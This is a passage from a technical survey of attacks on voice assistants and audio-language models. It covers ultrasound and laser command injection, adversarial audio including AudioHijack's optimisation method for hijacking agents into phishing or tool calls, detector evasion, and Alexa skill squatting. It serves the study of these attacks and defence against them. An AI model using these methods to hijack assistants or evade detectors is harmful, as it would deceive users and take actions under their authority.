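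An attacker can avoid some obstacles by sending the ultrasound through furniture. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attached a small transmitter to the underside of a table and attacked phones lying on top. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts the command, so the researchers trained a speech generator to compensate in advance. The median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for getting a command carried out. The range was 1.13 to 1.58 metres, depending on the table's material. Someone has to enter the room beforehand to plant the transmitter, but need not be there during the attack.

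#### Ordinary loudspeakers

Zhang and colleagues suggested that an attacker could also hide inaudible commands in an online video, which would play them in other people's homes. However, most phones and their speakers reproduce ultrasound poorly, and when the researchers used the lowest carrier frequencies on a phone, they heard a sound like crickets.

NUIT (2023), short for Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan, uses frequencies near the upper limit of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can play, so the attacker does not have to bring special equipment near the victim. Like DolphinAttack and MetaAttack, it assumes that the target device is idle and that nobody is looking at its screen. Ning and colleagues also cite NUIT for turning the assistant's volume down first so that its spoken reply does not reveal the attack.

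### Commands carried by light

A laser can reach much further than ultrasound and works through a closed window. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser beam at a device's microphone opening and varied the beam's brightness in step with a recorded command. The microphone's output followed the changes in brightness. This attack doesn't need the squared term, because the brightness already carries the command at speech frequencies.

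To find out why a microphone responds to light, the researchers opened one and aimed the laser at each part in turn. The signal was strongest when the beam hit the chip that converts the movement of the microphone's membrane into a voltage. Light creates a current in the chip's transistors, and the circuit treats this current as a signal from the membrane. After the researchers covered the chip with opaque epoxy, light on the chip had no effect, but light on the membrane still produced a signal. They concluded that light probably also makes the membrane vibrate, and that a beam through the microphone opening may produce both effects.

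The researchers tested 17 devices with four commands, including one to open a garage door. An attack counted as successful only if the device recognised all four commands three times in a row. They tested laser powers of 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for consumer laser pointers in the United States, and 60 milliwatts, which some pointers sold online exceed.

| Device | Minimum power at 30 cm | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
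|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 1.7 mW | 70 m | At least 50 m |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| Echo Dot, third generation | 9 mW | Not tested | At least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini | 16 mW | Not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | Not tested | 10 m |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | Not tested | 5 m |

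"At least" means the attack still worked at the far end of the corridor. The researchers tested the stronger laser in a shorter corridor for safety. Performance fell sharply at the limit of the range. The Google Home Mini recognised nearly every command at 20 metres and none at 27.

In the corridor tests, the microphone faced the laser, which is unrealistic for a speaker with its microphones on top. The researchers therefore placed a Google Home upright by a fourth-floor window and aimed at it from a bell tower 75 metres away. The 5-milliwatt beam went through closed double glazing and the speaker accepted the commands, even though wind made the beam wobble.

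The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and a way to aim the laser at it, such as a telephoto lens on a geared tripod. A modified laser flashlight made aiming much easier because its beam covered the whole speaker, but it worked only to about 10 metres. The owner might notice the spot of light, although an invisible infrared laser also worked in a close-range test. The speaker's indicator lights still come on when it accepts a command, and the attacker can't prevent that.

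#### What the commands could open

Sugawara and colleagues also tested what a command could do once an assistant had accepted it. They say they used voice commands in these tests but do not say that they sent each one by laser. Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases by an unfamiliar voice but let the same voice unlock doors. An August smart lock required a PIN but allowed unlimited guesses, so a program that spoke one number after another eventually unlocked it. Assistant-enabled garage door openers often required no PIN.

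The researchers could unlock the doors and trunk of a Tesla Model S without a PIN through an unofficial integration, but could not start the car. They could open a Ford's doors and start its engine remotely, though the engine stopped as soon as they shifted out of "Park".

### Whether this is device hacking

Ultrasound and laser attacks depend on a physical flaw in the microphone, so they look more like conventional device hacking than the Burger King advertisement did. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define a class of attacks in which a sensor's digital reading no longer matches the physical quantity it should measure. This class includes ultrasound that a microphone records as speech and, by the same definition, laser light. A television advertisement falls outside the class because the microphone records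 its sound correctly.

There is a good case for calling this hacking, because the attacker exploits a defect in a particular component, the attack fails on devices with a better component, and the owner can't repair the defect by changing a password. But the attacker gains very little control over the microphone. He does not log in to anything or install any code, and the effect ends when the signal stops. If the same microphone were in a dictation machine, he could only add a false sentence to a recording.

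The harm comes when the assistant responds to that sentence by sending a valid command with the household's authority, as in the earlier cases. The attack is therefore most accurately described as a hardware attack on the microphone that delivers an audio injection to the assistant.

This distinction also affects which fix to choose. A better microphone would stop the ultrasound, but the attacker could still play the same sentence aloud. A reliable check before the window opens would stop the command however it arrived, but the microphone would still record false speech, which could end up in a phone call or a dictated message.

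### Defences at the microphone

The microphone has to reject ultrasound before distortion shifts the command to speech frequencies. Strengthening the existing low-pass filter would not help, because the shift happens before the signal reaches it. Zhang and colleagues recommend redesigning microphones to reject ultrasound and cite the iPhone 6 Plus as a phone that resisted well. For existing microphones, they propose adding a circuit before the filter to detect a modulated ultrasonic signal, recover the command from it and subtract that command from the recording. Ordinary speech would pass through unchanged because it has no matching ultrasonic signal.

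Blocking light requires a different physical barrier. Sugawara and colleagues suggest either a plate or shutter inside the microphone that blocks straight beams while sound travels around it, or an opaque cover over the opening. The barrier must also block infrared and ultraviolet. Some manufacturers already cover the chip with opaque resin, but the epoxy experiment suggests that this alone isn't enough, because the membrane also responded to light.

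#### Detecting a false recording

A maker may be able to update the software in speakers it has already sold, but it can't replace their microphones. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ordinary recordings of "Hey Siri" from ones recovered from ultrasound, which differed noticeably between 500 and 1,000 Hz. It classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but only seven were attacks, so the true detection rate could be as low as about 65% at the 95% confidence level.

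Ning and colleagues later rebuilt LipRead's detector and ran it 30 times on each of several phones. It detected more than 90% of attacks on five models but less than 63.3% on four others, including the iPhone 14 Pro. A manufacturer would probably have to tune and test such a detector for each microphone it uses.

Comparing the signals from a smart speaker's microphones can expose both kinds of attack. Researchers have used small differences in timing between microphones to detect ultrasound. A narrow laser beam produces a signal in only one microphone, so a speaker could ignore any command that the others did not record. None of the devices in the *Light Commands* tests appeared to do this, because the attack worked with a beam on a single microphone. An attacker could respond with several lasers or with a beam wide enough to cover the whole device, like the flashlight's.

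#### Jamming

Liu and colleagues propose that the phone continuously play a quiet high-frequency signal designed to confuse a speech recogniser. When the user speaks normally, the signal stays at high frequency and has little effect. When an ultrasonic attack arrives, its carrier mixes with the signal in the microphone and brings both the command and the signal down to speech frequencies, where the signal garbles the command.

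In tests at 50 centimetres, this jamming blocked more than 98% of attempts to wake the assistant by three ultrasonic attacks, while spoken wake words still worked. However, the jamming signal is at 18 kHz, in a range Zhang and colleagues avoided for their attack because children can hear it. A household with children might not tolerate a smart speaker that played it all day. This kind of jamming also does not stop commands sent by laser.

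### Tests on newer speakers

There is little evidence on current smart speakers. Ning and colleagues successfully attacked a fifth-generation Echo Dot, a 2022 model, with ultrasound. Liu and colleagues tested only phones, the newest of which included a Samsung Galaxy S24. Neither study reports testing Alexa+ or Gemini for Home, and the laser results date from 2019 and 2020. These experiments do not show whether a speaker on sale in 2026 would respond to either attack.

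Switching to LLMs does not remove the weakness, because the false signal arises before the recogniser receives anything. It might even help the attacker, because an LLM can often work out what a slightly garbled request means, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted a command as a failure if the recogniser got a single word wrong.

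## Recordings altered to steer the listening model

An attacker can exploit the model that interprets sound by altering an ordinary recording, such as a song or a voicemail. A computer changes the recording slightly, thousands of times over, until the model responds the way the attacker wants. Ideally, a person who plays the result still hears only the original. Researchers call this adversarial audio. It differs from ultrasound and laser attacks, which deliver a complete spoken command that the recogniser transcribes correctly.

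The first attacks of this kind made a speech recogniser transcribe a command that people listening to the recording could not make out. Newer ones make audio-language models, which take in sound directly, produce the attacker's chosen answer or tool call. Researchers have had more success with both kinds when supplying a sound file than when playing the sound through a loudspeaker. An assistant that summarises a voicemail receives a file, while a smart speaker picks up sound from a television through the air.

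### Commands that sound like noise

A speech recogniser typically cuts a recording into frames of about 20 milliseconds, reduces each frame to a few numbers that describe its dominant frequencies, and discards the rest. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) converted a spoken command into such numbers and back into sound, which removed details that people need to understand speech but the recogniser ignores. They could not see inside Google's recogniser, so they adjusted the process by trial and error until they could no longer understand the command themselves but a phone still accepted it.

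The researchers tested an Android phone and an iPhone, both running Google's voice app, with loudspeakers about three metres away. The phones recognised the distorted "OK Google" in 38 of 40 attempts, but fewer than a quarter of the transcriptions by paid listeners had the right meaning. A distorted command to turn on airplane mode was about as hard for people to understand, but it worked in only 18 of 40 attempts. The researchers had thought the distorted "call 911" was unintelligible, but 94% of listeners understood it, which shows how hard it is to judge such a sound by ear when you already know the words.

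Their second attack targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, and used white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. This time the computer generated the sound from scratch, and only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners captured the meaning. But the attack worked only when Sphinx received the file directly. When the researchers played the sound through a loudspeaker and recorded it, Sphinx could not transcribe the command.

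One cause was that the computed waveform contained sharp spikes, which a loudspeaker's membrane can't move fast enough to reproduce. The researchers penalised spikes in the calculation and mathematically modelled how playback changes a sound. Neither step was enough, so they made the loudspeaker and microphone part of the process. The computer played each piece of the sound, compared the recording with what Sphinx needed, corrected the difference and tried again, up to 50 times. Producing one short command took 32 hours. Sphinx then recognised 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away.

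The researchers could reuse that file indefinitely, but only on the same loudspeaker. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) later described this as a general weakness of hidden commands, which often depended on a specific recognition model and specific microphones and speakers. Android Police (2018) reported that the 2016 team had issued hidden commands to Google Home and Amazon Echo, but the attacks in the paper were on the two phones and on Sphinx.

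### Any recording, any transcript

A burst of noise may attract attention even if nobody understands it, so Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, hid the command in an existing recording. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural-network speech recogniser, and again had white-box access.

If x is the original recording, δ the change and t the text the attacker wants, the computer looks for the δ that will

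minimise |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), while keeping δ below a loudness limit

The first term keeps the change small. The second, ℓ, measures how far the recogniser is from producing t, and c sets the balance between the two. Because the attacker knows the model's parameters, they can calculate how a tiny change to each point of the waveform would affect the total. The computer makes all those changes at once and repeats the calculation. When it finds a δ that makes the recogniser produce t, it lowers the loudness limit and continues until it can't find a quieter δ that does the same.

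Carlini and Wagner took 100 speech recordings and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. They then altered the recordings so that DeepSpeech produced every one of those transcripts exactly. On average, the peak of the added sound was 31 decibels below the peak of the recording, or about one thirty-fifth as high. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, although this needed a louder change.

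Adding random noise to these recordings undid the attack, even when the noise was too faint to affect ordinary transcription. The researchers could make recordings that survived such noise, but the alteration had to be about 10 decibels louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. To survive MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 decibels louder.

None of the recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker. The computer had fitted δ to the exact values in a file, and playback alters all of them. The loudspeaker strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, the walls reflect delayed copies of the sound, and the microphone adds its own distortion and noise. Android Police covered the paper and warned about what malicious clips could make unsecured devices do. But Carlini and Wagner described the real-world threat from their recordings as limited, though they expected later work to solve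 the playback problem.

### Commands inside songs

*CommanderSong* appeared the same month. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands such as "Echo, open the front door" in pop, rock, rap and soft music. They targeted Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, with full knowledge of how it worked. When they fed the songs to Kaldi directly as audio files, it recognised the intended command in every one.

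To prepare a song for playback, they added random noise to the calculation:

minimise ‖g(x + μ + n) − b‖

Here x is the song, μ is the change made to it, and n is the noise. The function g is the recogniser's analysis of the sound, and b is the result needed for it to recognise the command. A change that gives the right result despite the noise is more likely to work in a real room. Unlike the 2016 team, the researchers did not have to measure each loudspeaker in advance.

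Yuan and colleagues played two commands through three loudspeakers at an iPhone 1.5 metres away and gave the phone's recordings to the speech recogniser Kaldi. Success rates ranged from 60 to 96%, depending on the command and the loudspeaker. The rates are based on correctly recognised words, not complete commands, so the share of usable commands may have been lower. The phone's recorder and Kaldi stood in for a real voice assistant because the researchers did not know of a commercial device that used Kaldi.

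The changes also became much louder. The added sound had less than 4% of the song's power in the file versions and about 70% in the loudspeaker versions. In an online survey of 204 people, 15 to 28% noticed something abnormal in the file versions, depending on the type of music, compared with an average of 65% for the loudspeaker versions. Many of them blamed the loudspeaker or thought it sounded like a radio, and nobody identified a word of the command.

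Some of the songs also worked on software that the researchers could not inspect. A phone app from the Chinese company iFLYTEK consistently transcribed one song as "open the door", even when the song came from a YouTube video or a small radio transmitter. The app is a dictation tool, so it only displayed the words. It never transcribed "airplane mode on". DeepSpeech transcribed none of the commands.

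Altered recordings designed to work when played aloud in a room can also get past a simple defence. Yuan and colleagues added noise to incoming sound and checked whether the transcript changed. This exposed the recordings meant to be fed in as files but not those meant for loudspeakers, because the team had built the latter to withstand noise. They report that reducing the recording's sampling rate worked against both.

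### From a wrong transcript to a chosen answer

A speech recogniser only transcribes words, but an audio-language model also decides what to say or do next, so an attacker can target its response directly. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of this with sound. It targeted PandaGPT, an open-source chatbot that accepts images and audio.

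Researchers first added spoken instructions to a recording, but PandaGPT did not follow them. They also considered making the model's internal representation of the sound match that of a written instruction, which is difficult because the model represents sound and text too differently. They succeeded by choosing the model's reply in advance and altering the recording until the model gave it.

A model's reply can influence the rest of a conversation because it becomes part of the context for later replies. If the first reply says the model will follow an instruction, later replies tend to follow it. One altered sound made PandaGPT mention Italy in its later answers, and another made it give the user a phishing message.

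This was indirect prompt injection, and the chatbot did not need internet access. Someone only had to receive an audio clip by email or WhatsApp and ask the model about it.

The attack had obvious weaknesses. The instruction appeared in the model's first reply, where the user could read it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not limit how much they changed the sound, and they reported examples instead of success rates. They also had full access to the model and optimised each recording for a small set of likely questions.

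### AudioHijack

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed most of these weaknesses with a method they call AudioHijack, described in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. The attacker is a third party who can change only the audio file and can't see or control the user's request, which may be typed or spoken. The attacker does know the architecture and parameters of the target model or of a closely related one.

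A user might ask for a summary of a recorded meeting or the name of a piece of music. Chen and colleagues also mention online meetings where a participant's audio reaches the assistant, and agents that fetch recordings from messages and web pages without being asked each time.

#### The calculation

The computer alters the recording to reduce the sum of three quantities:

total = L_response + α · L_echo + β · L_attention

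The constants α and β set the relative importance of the last two. The first quantity measures how unlikely the model is to give the attacker's chosen response r. For one user request c and altered recording x̂, it is

−log P(r | x̂, c)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to r. If the probability is 1, the value is zero. At a probability of 1%, it is about 4.6. Chen and colleagues average this over a set of sample requests, usually 100, because the attacker can't know what the user will ask. A recording that works with all of them will probably work with others.

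The response r can be a sentence, such as a false statement or an agreement to carry out a task. It can also be a tool call in the exact format the surrounding software expects. The recording then need not contain a spoken order, so a filter that transcribed it and searched the text for suspicious instructions might find nothing.

#### Attention

The third quantity, L_attention, deals with competition from the user's request. In a language model, attention is a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Chen and colleagues noticed that their attack tended to fail when most of the weight went to the request and little to the recording. They added the penalty

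L_attention = max(κ − W, 0)

where W is the average weight that the tokens of the chosen response give to the recording, and κ is a minimum set by the attacker. The penalty disappears once W reaches κ.

The researchers tested both measures, using many training requests and adding an attention penalty, on Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. Recordings optimised for a single request succeeded with 18 to 65% of new requests, depending on the goal. With many training requests, the success rate was always above 77%. The attention penalty added another 1 to 14 percentage points, and more when there was only one training request. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variety of requests. Even 20 training requests gave success rates above 64%.

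#### Disguise as echo

In a room, a listener hears a sound together with many delayed, weaker copies from the walls. Echo can be written as

y(t) = h₀x(t) + h₁x(t − 1) + h₂x(t − 2) + …

where x is the original sound and each h gives the strength of one copy. AudioHijack divides the recording into short pieces and adjusts the h values separately for each piece, starting from the echo of a real room. The second quantity in the total, L_echo, is the distance between the result and the original recording with that ordinary echo. This makes the attack sound like a recording from a slightly reverberant room, while the older method of adding a separate signal tends to leave an electronic hiss.

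The researchers measured the remaining difference at less than one seven-hundredth of the power of the sound, and music hid it best. They compared the altered recording with a version that already had echo, not with the clean original, so someone familiar with the original might notice the echo. The paper calls the attack imperceptible, but the researchers tested no human listeners, so the claim rests entirely on such measurements.

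#### Models that turn sound into codes

Some audio-language models first convert sound into a sequence of codes from a fixed list. A tiny change in the sound usually leaves the codes the same, so an attacker can't tell whether the change helped. Chen and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing choice of a code with a smooth approximation while calculating how to alter the recording.

This worked on two of the three models that use only codes, but its success rates on SpeechGPT were only 15 to 42%. SpeechGPT's list has only 1,000 codes, compared with more than 16,300 for the other two, which gives the attacker fewer ways to make fine adjustments. SpeechGPT's resistance appears to be a side effect of its coarse representation of sound, which would be unattractive to copy as a defence.

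### What the attack achieved

Chen and colleagues tested 13 openly available models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each altered recording was 15 seconds long, and they tried it with 100 requests not used in training. On all 13 models, they tried to make the model claim it could not hear the audio, refuse a request, state something false, pass on a phishing link or adopt a different persona. Average success on these five goals ranged from 84 to 94%. Three other language models judged whether each response showed the intended behaviour.

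The range of 79 to 96% in the paper's summary is slightly misleading, because both ends come from a separate test of tool misuse on the only three models that could use tools. The researchers gave these models tools for web search, file download, calendar listing and email. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model made the attacker's call correctly. Where there are two figures, the researchers tried both a plain sentence and a ready-made tool call as the chosen response.

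| Action | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.99–1.00 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.91–0.96 |
| File download | 0.86–1.00 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.89–0.95 |
| Calendar listing, then email | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

For downloads, the ready-made tool call worked better than a plain sentence on all three models. With the plain sentence, the model still had to turn it into a valid call and sometimes got the details wrong. Chen and colleagues think developers have trained these models so heavily to produce structured output that the models do it too readily.

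The lowest figure, 0.59, is for a two-step attack in which the model was supposed to read the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. Success required the model to call the tools, use the correct syntax and supply the right details. For Voxtral-Mini, this came to

0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59

so nearly all the loss occurred at the first step. The attacker's text appeared in 89% of responses, but Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email. Such a question helps only if the user recognises that something is wrong and declines.

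#### Length

A 10-second altered recording was nearly always long enough, with success rates of at least 75% on Voxtral-Mini. The attacker can also alter only part of a longer recording. In a test on Gemma-3n, a small open model from Google, altering 15 seconds worked in 97% of attempts with a one-minute clip but only 58% with a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the success rate to 89%.

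These tests only tried to make the model claim that it could not hear the audio. An attack that aims to trigger a tool call would probably do worse, because the call has to be exact. Little computing is needed, since the ten-minute clip took less than two hours on two graphics processors. A voicemail or a voice message in a family chat is well within the lengths tested.

### The commercial agents

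Chen and colleagues then sent recordings to three commercial models: Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small from Mistral AI. Tool misuse succeeded at a rate of 0.58 on Phi-4-Multimodal, 0.65 on Voxtral Mini and 0.41 on Voxtral Small.

The paper's "voice agents" were models that developers access through a programming interface, not smart speakers like the Echo. The researchers submitted audio files, and the agents had the same search, download, calendar and email tools as before. None of these tools controlled a household device.

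The success rates also need adjusting because the researchers used only attempts that had already succeeded on a model running on their own computers, choosing 50 for each type of goal. Each attempt paired a recording with a user request. An attacker can also test recordings beforehand and discard the bad ones, but can't choose what the user will ask. If attempts that failed locally would also have failed online, the rates for tool misuse would fall to about 0.50, 0.56 and 0.35.

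The attacker also had the tool definitions. The researchers did not know how the commercial services present tools to the model internally, but they had used the same definitions during training. Someone who wanted to open a window through Alexa+ would have to discover or guess the relevant tool's name and the details it needs. Choosing a plain sentence as the response might avoid this problem, since the model would then write the call itself, but Chen and colleagues did not test an attack without the definitions.

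#### How much access the attacker needs

For two of the three commercial agents, the attacker had an openly available version of nearly the same model. Voxtral Small was a harder target because the attacker made the recordings using Voxtral-Mini, a smaller related model. The two share an audio encoder, the component that turns sound into numbers for the language model, but their language models differ. Against Voxtral Small, phishing links, in which every character must be correct, succeeded in only 14% of attempts, while most other goals succeeded in about half.

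In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) altered recordings using only the encoder, without access to the language model. They report consistently high success on one open model, Qwen2-Audio, with a single change that works across different recordings and speakers. An attacker who can obtain a product's encoder may therefore not need the rest of the model.

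Neither study shows that a recording made using one family of models works on an unrelated one. Chen and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Their attack hijacked Gemma-3n, which Google has published, but they did not test the same recordings on Gemini. They attacked only models that take in sound directly. If an assistant first converts a voicemail into text, its LLM receives only the transcript, so the attacker has to fool the speech recogniser instead, as Carlini and Wagner did.

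### Defences against altered recordings

Chen and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft and Mistral AI and tested several defences. They first added a warning to the model's instructions, with examples of a normal and a hijacked response. For most attack goals, this lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points. The attack does not depend on making an order seem legitimate, so a written warning does little to stop it.

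They next asked the model to check whether its own response matched the user's request. This check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal responses. In a thousand recordings with one attack among them, it would produce about 40 false alarms and probably miss the attack. It did better with conspicuous behaviour such as a phishing link, but almost never caught false claims that the audio was inaudible, which look like ordinary replies.

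Other tests relied on the fragility of adversarial audio. The researchers hid part of the recording from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, this test missed 21 to 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of normal recordings. Filtering or resampling the sound, which had exposed many attacks on speech recognisers, did little better than chance. The echo-like changes probably survive such processing.

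An altered recording works by drawing an unusual amount of attention away from the user's request, and the most successful detector was a simple classifier that recognised this pattern. It detected 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew about the detector. They lowered κ, the minimum attention in the calculation, and the detection rate fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than ten percentage points.

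A homeowner can't install this detector, because it needs access to the model's internal weights during each response. Amazon, Google or Apple could run it on their own servers, but they would have to decide what happens after an alarm. Its 69% detection rate is too low for them to rely on it alone to protect anything as serious as a lock.

### Playing an altered recording aloud

AudioHijack's results all come from audio files. Chen and colleagues report no test through a loudspeaker, and their discussion of limitations doesn't mention playback, although it says they left real devices for future work. A real room would add its own echo to the artificial one, and the published results don't show whether the attack would still work or whether the extra echo would spoil its carefully chosen values.

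Other recent work shows that some altered speech still disrupts recognition after being played aloud in a room. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) played altered speech through a loudspeaker, recorded it on smartphones and measured the recogniser's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words relative to the correct text. The rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played the same way. An attacker could use this to make an assistant misunderstand its owner, but the error rate doesn't show whether the attacker could make the recogniser produce a chosen sentence, such as a command to open a window. The test also used a single indoor set-up, with the phones facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed.

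Optimisation may not be necessary. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which a third party plays sound while the user is speaking to an agent. The attacker, who knows nothing about the model's internals, uses a real spoken instruction but makes it hard for people to notice, for example by speeding it up, translating it into another language, distorting it to resemble background noise or moving it to ultrasound. The attacker also words it like a system update or a new task.

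These methods hijacked Gemini 3 Pro in 69.10% of attempts on average across eight kinds of task, including smart-home control. Liu and colleagues measured this using generated audio and simulated tools in a sandbox, and they caution that a real product might not carry out the same actions. They also tested selected attacks in physical settings, including on a commercial phone with the Doubao AI assistant. Some attacks still worked at different distances and angles, which the researchers describe as evidence from individual cases.

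One proposed defence separates overlapping sounds and checks whether the instructions come from the same speaker. It detected up to 96% of attacks without needing a stored sample of the owner's voice. False alarms became more common when several people talked at once, which could make the defence hard to use in a busy kitchen.

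## Requests routed to an attacker's voice app

An attacker can also take over a request that the owner speaks, by getting the assistant to open the attacker's app instead of the one the owner wanted. Voice matching and tests for live speech don't help, because the voice is live and belongs to the owner.

Alexa skills are third-party voice apps that run on their developers' servers. When a user asks Alexa to open one, Amazon's cloud looks for a skill with a matching name and sends the request to its server as text. Until April 2017, users had to enable a skill in their account first. Since then, saying the name has been enough. An attacker who registers a skill whose name Alexa confuses with that of a genuine skill can therefore receive requests from people who have never heard of the attacker's skill. Researchers call this skill squatting.

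### Words that Alexa mishears consistently

To squat a skill reliably, an attacker needs a word that Alexa gets wrong in the same way each time. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, looked for such words in recordings of 188 single words spoken by 60 Americans, five men and five women from each of six dialect regions. They built a skill that returned the text Alexa sent it. Alexa sometimes transcribed the same recording differently, so they submitted each one 50 times and collected 572,319 transcripts.

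Alexa got 68.9% of them right. Many of its mistakes varied too much to be useful to an attacker. It misheard "unadvised" in 147 different ways, for example. The researchers therefore selected words that Alexa misheard more than half the time and that it mistook for the same wrong word in more than half of those errors. Of the 188 words, 24 met both conditions. Eight of these were confused with words that sound the same, such as "sail" and "sale", and ten with words that differ by a single speech sound.

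"Luck", one of the ten, differs from "lock" only in its vowel, and Alexa often transcribes "luck" as "lock". If no skill is called Lock, the mistake may do no harm, because Alexa can often still find a genuine skill called Luck. But if an attacker registers a skill called Lock, the wrong text matches that skill exactly. In the researchers' test, 81.9% of requests for Luck opened Lock. An attacker could use the same method to target Test Your Luck, a skill in Amazon's store, by registering one called Test Your Lock.

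To find out whether the attack worked on unfamiliar voices, Kumar and colleagues split the speakers into two groups of 30. Recordings from one group yielded 27 confusable words, and the researchers built a pair of skills for each. They then made requests with the other group's recordings, five times each. Alexa opened the attacker's skill at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs. This is a generous way to count, since a single success was enough. The average success rate across all 27 pairs was about 59%, and it varied widely:

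| Name the user says | Attacker's name | Requests that opened the attacker's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Call | 100% |
| Luck | Lock | 81.9% |
| Wet | What | 62.1% |
| Bean | Been | 17.8% |
| Main | Maine | 3.1% |
| Boil | Boyle | 0% |

Alexa misheard "boil" every time in the transcription test, nearly always as "Boyle", yet it never opened the skill called Boyle. The researchers found no explanation, but this means an attacker can't predict success from transcription errors alone.

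Some pairs worked mainly on one group of speakers. Requests for "Fade" opened a skill called Feed 59.0% of the time when the speaker was from the Mid-Atlantic region, compared with 14.7% overall. An attacker could use such a pair to target customers of a regional bank, for example.

Kumar and colleagues ran all these tests in Amazon's developer environment and never published a squatted skill, so they don't know how many users would open one by mistake. They found 381 pairs of confusable names already in the store. One user of Phish Geek, a skill about the band Phish, complained that it gave facts about fish, probably because Alexa had opened Fish Geek. The researchers had no clear evidence that anyone had chosen such names to deceive.

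A user's mistake can also send a request to the attacker's app. *SkillFence* (2022) describes attacks that rely on slips of the tongue, such as asking for "the truth bank skill" instead of "the true bank skill".

### Names that extend a genuine name

Squatting can work even when the user makes no mistake and Alexa hears every word correctly. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, found that Alexa opened the skill with the longest name that matched the request. If someone said "open Sleep Sounds please" and a skill called Sleep Sounds Please existed, Alexa opened it instead of Sleep Sounds.

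People often add such words. The researchers surveyed 156 owners of Amazon Echo and Google Home speakers and found that more than 85% used natural phrasing of this kind. Among the Echo owners, 64% said they would add "please".

The researchers then picked ten genuine skills from each company's store and created test skills whose names added a word to the originals. On Alexa, adding "please", "the" or "app" diverted the request for all ten, and adding "my" did so for seven. On Google Assistant, only "app" worked at first. But when the researchers respelled "please" and "my" as "plese" and "mai", the attack succeeded for all ten. Google seemed to be filtering names by their spelling, which doesn't block a misspelled name that sounds the same.

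#### A test on real users

Zhang and colleagues also published four skills that resembled Sleep and Relaxation Sounds, a popular skill that users opened by saying "sleep sounds". A fifth skill, with an unrelated name, served as a control. All five played sleep sounds and did nothing harmful.

Over three weeks, "sleep sounds please" had 325 users and the control had 200. The requests are better evidence of confusion than this difference, which proves little because people looking for sleep sounds might choose either name on purpose. Users of "sleep sounds please" made about twice as many unrecognised requests (1.11 per user, compared with 0.56 for the control). More than a fifth of the unrecognised requests to the imitations were for sounds that only the genuine skill offered, so at least some people believed they had opened it.

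#### Measuring how similar two names sound

To look for competing names in the stores, the researchers wrote each name as a sequence of speech sounds and calculated the cost of turning one name into another. Replacing sound α with sound β costs

WC(α, β) = 1 − (SF(α, β) + SF(β, α)) / (F(α) + F(β))

The values come from a dictionary's list of words with more than one pronunciation. F is how often a sound occurs in those words, and SF is how often one sound replaces another. For example, if two vowels occur 100 times each and replace each other 40 times in total, the penalty for swapping them is 1 − 40/200 = 0.8. Sounds that speakers often interchange therefore have a lower penalty.

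Of 19,670 third-party Alexa skills, 4,718 had at least one competitor at a maximum cost of 1. Many had the same name as another skill, which Amazon allowed, but 2,630 still had a competitor after the researchers excluded identical spellings. One skill was named "me a dog fact", which makes sense only as a way to catch people who say "tell me a dog fact" and want the popular skill "dog fact".

### Apps that pretend to close

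An open skill receives what the user says until it closes. The Echo's light shows that the device is active but not which skill is running, as *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) points out. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, most respondents took a goodbye or silence as a sign that a skill had closed.

A malicious skill can do either and stay open. After a skill's reply, Alexa waited six seconds for the user to speak, then played a follow-up prompt supplied by the skill. This prompt could be a silent recording of up to 90 seconds. Alexa waited another six seconds before it closed the skill, which gave the attacker

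6 + 90 + 6 = 102 seconds

A second silent recording, attached to the "Goodbye", raised this to 192 seconds. On Google Assistant the total was 384 seconds. If anyone in the room spoke while the device was listening, the skill received the words as text and could restart the wait, so it could stay open indefinitely.

Saying "stop" or "cancel" didn't necessarily close the skill, because Alexa passed those commands to the skill and relied on it to close itself. Only "exit" forced it to close, but 91% of the Alexa users in the survey said "stop" and just 14% said "exit".

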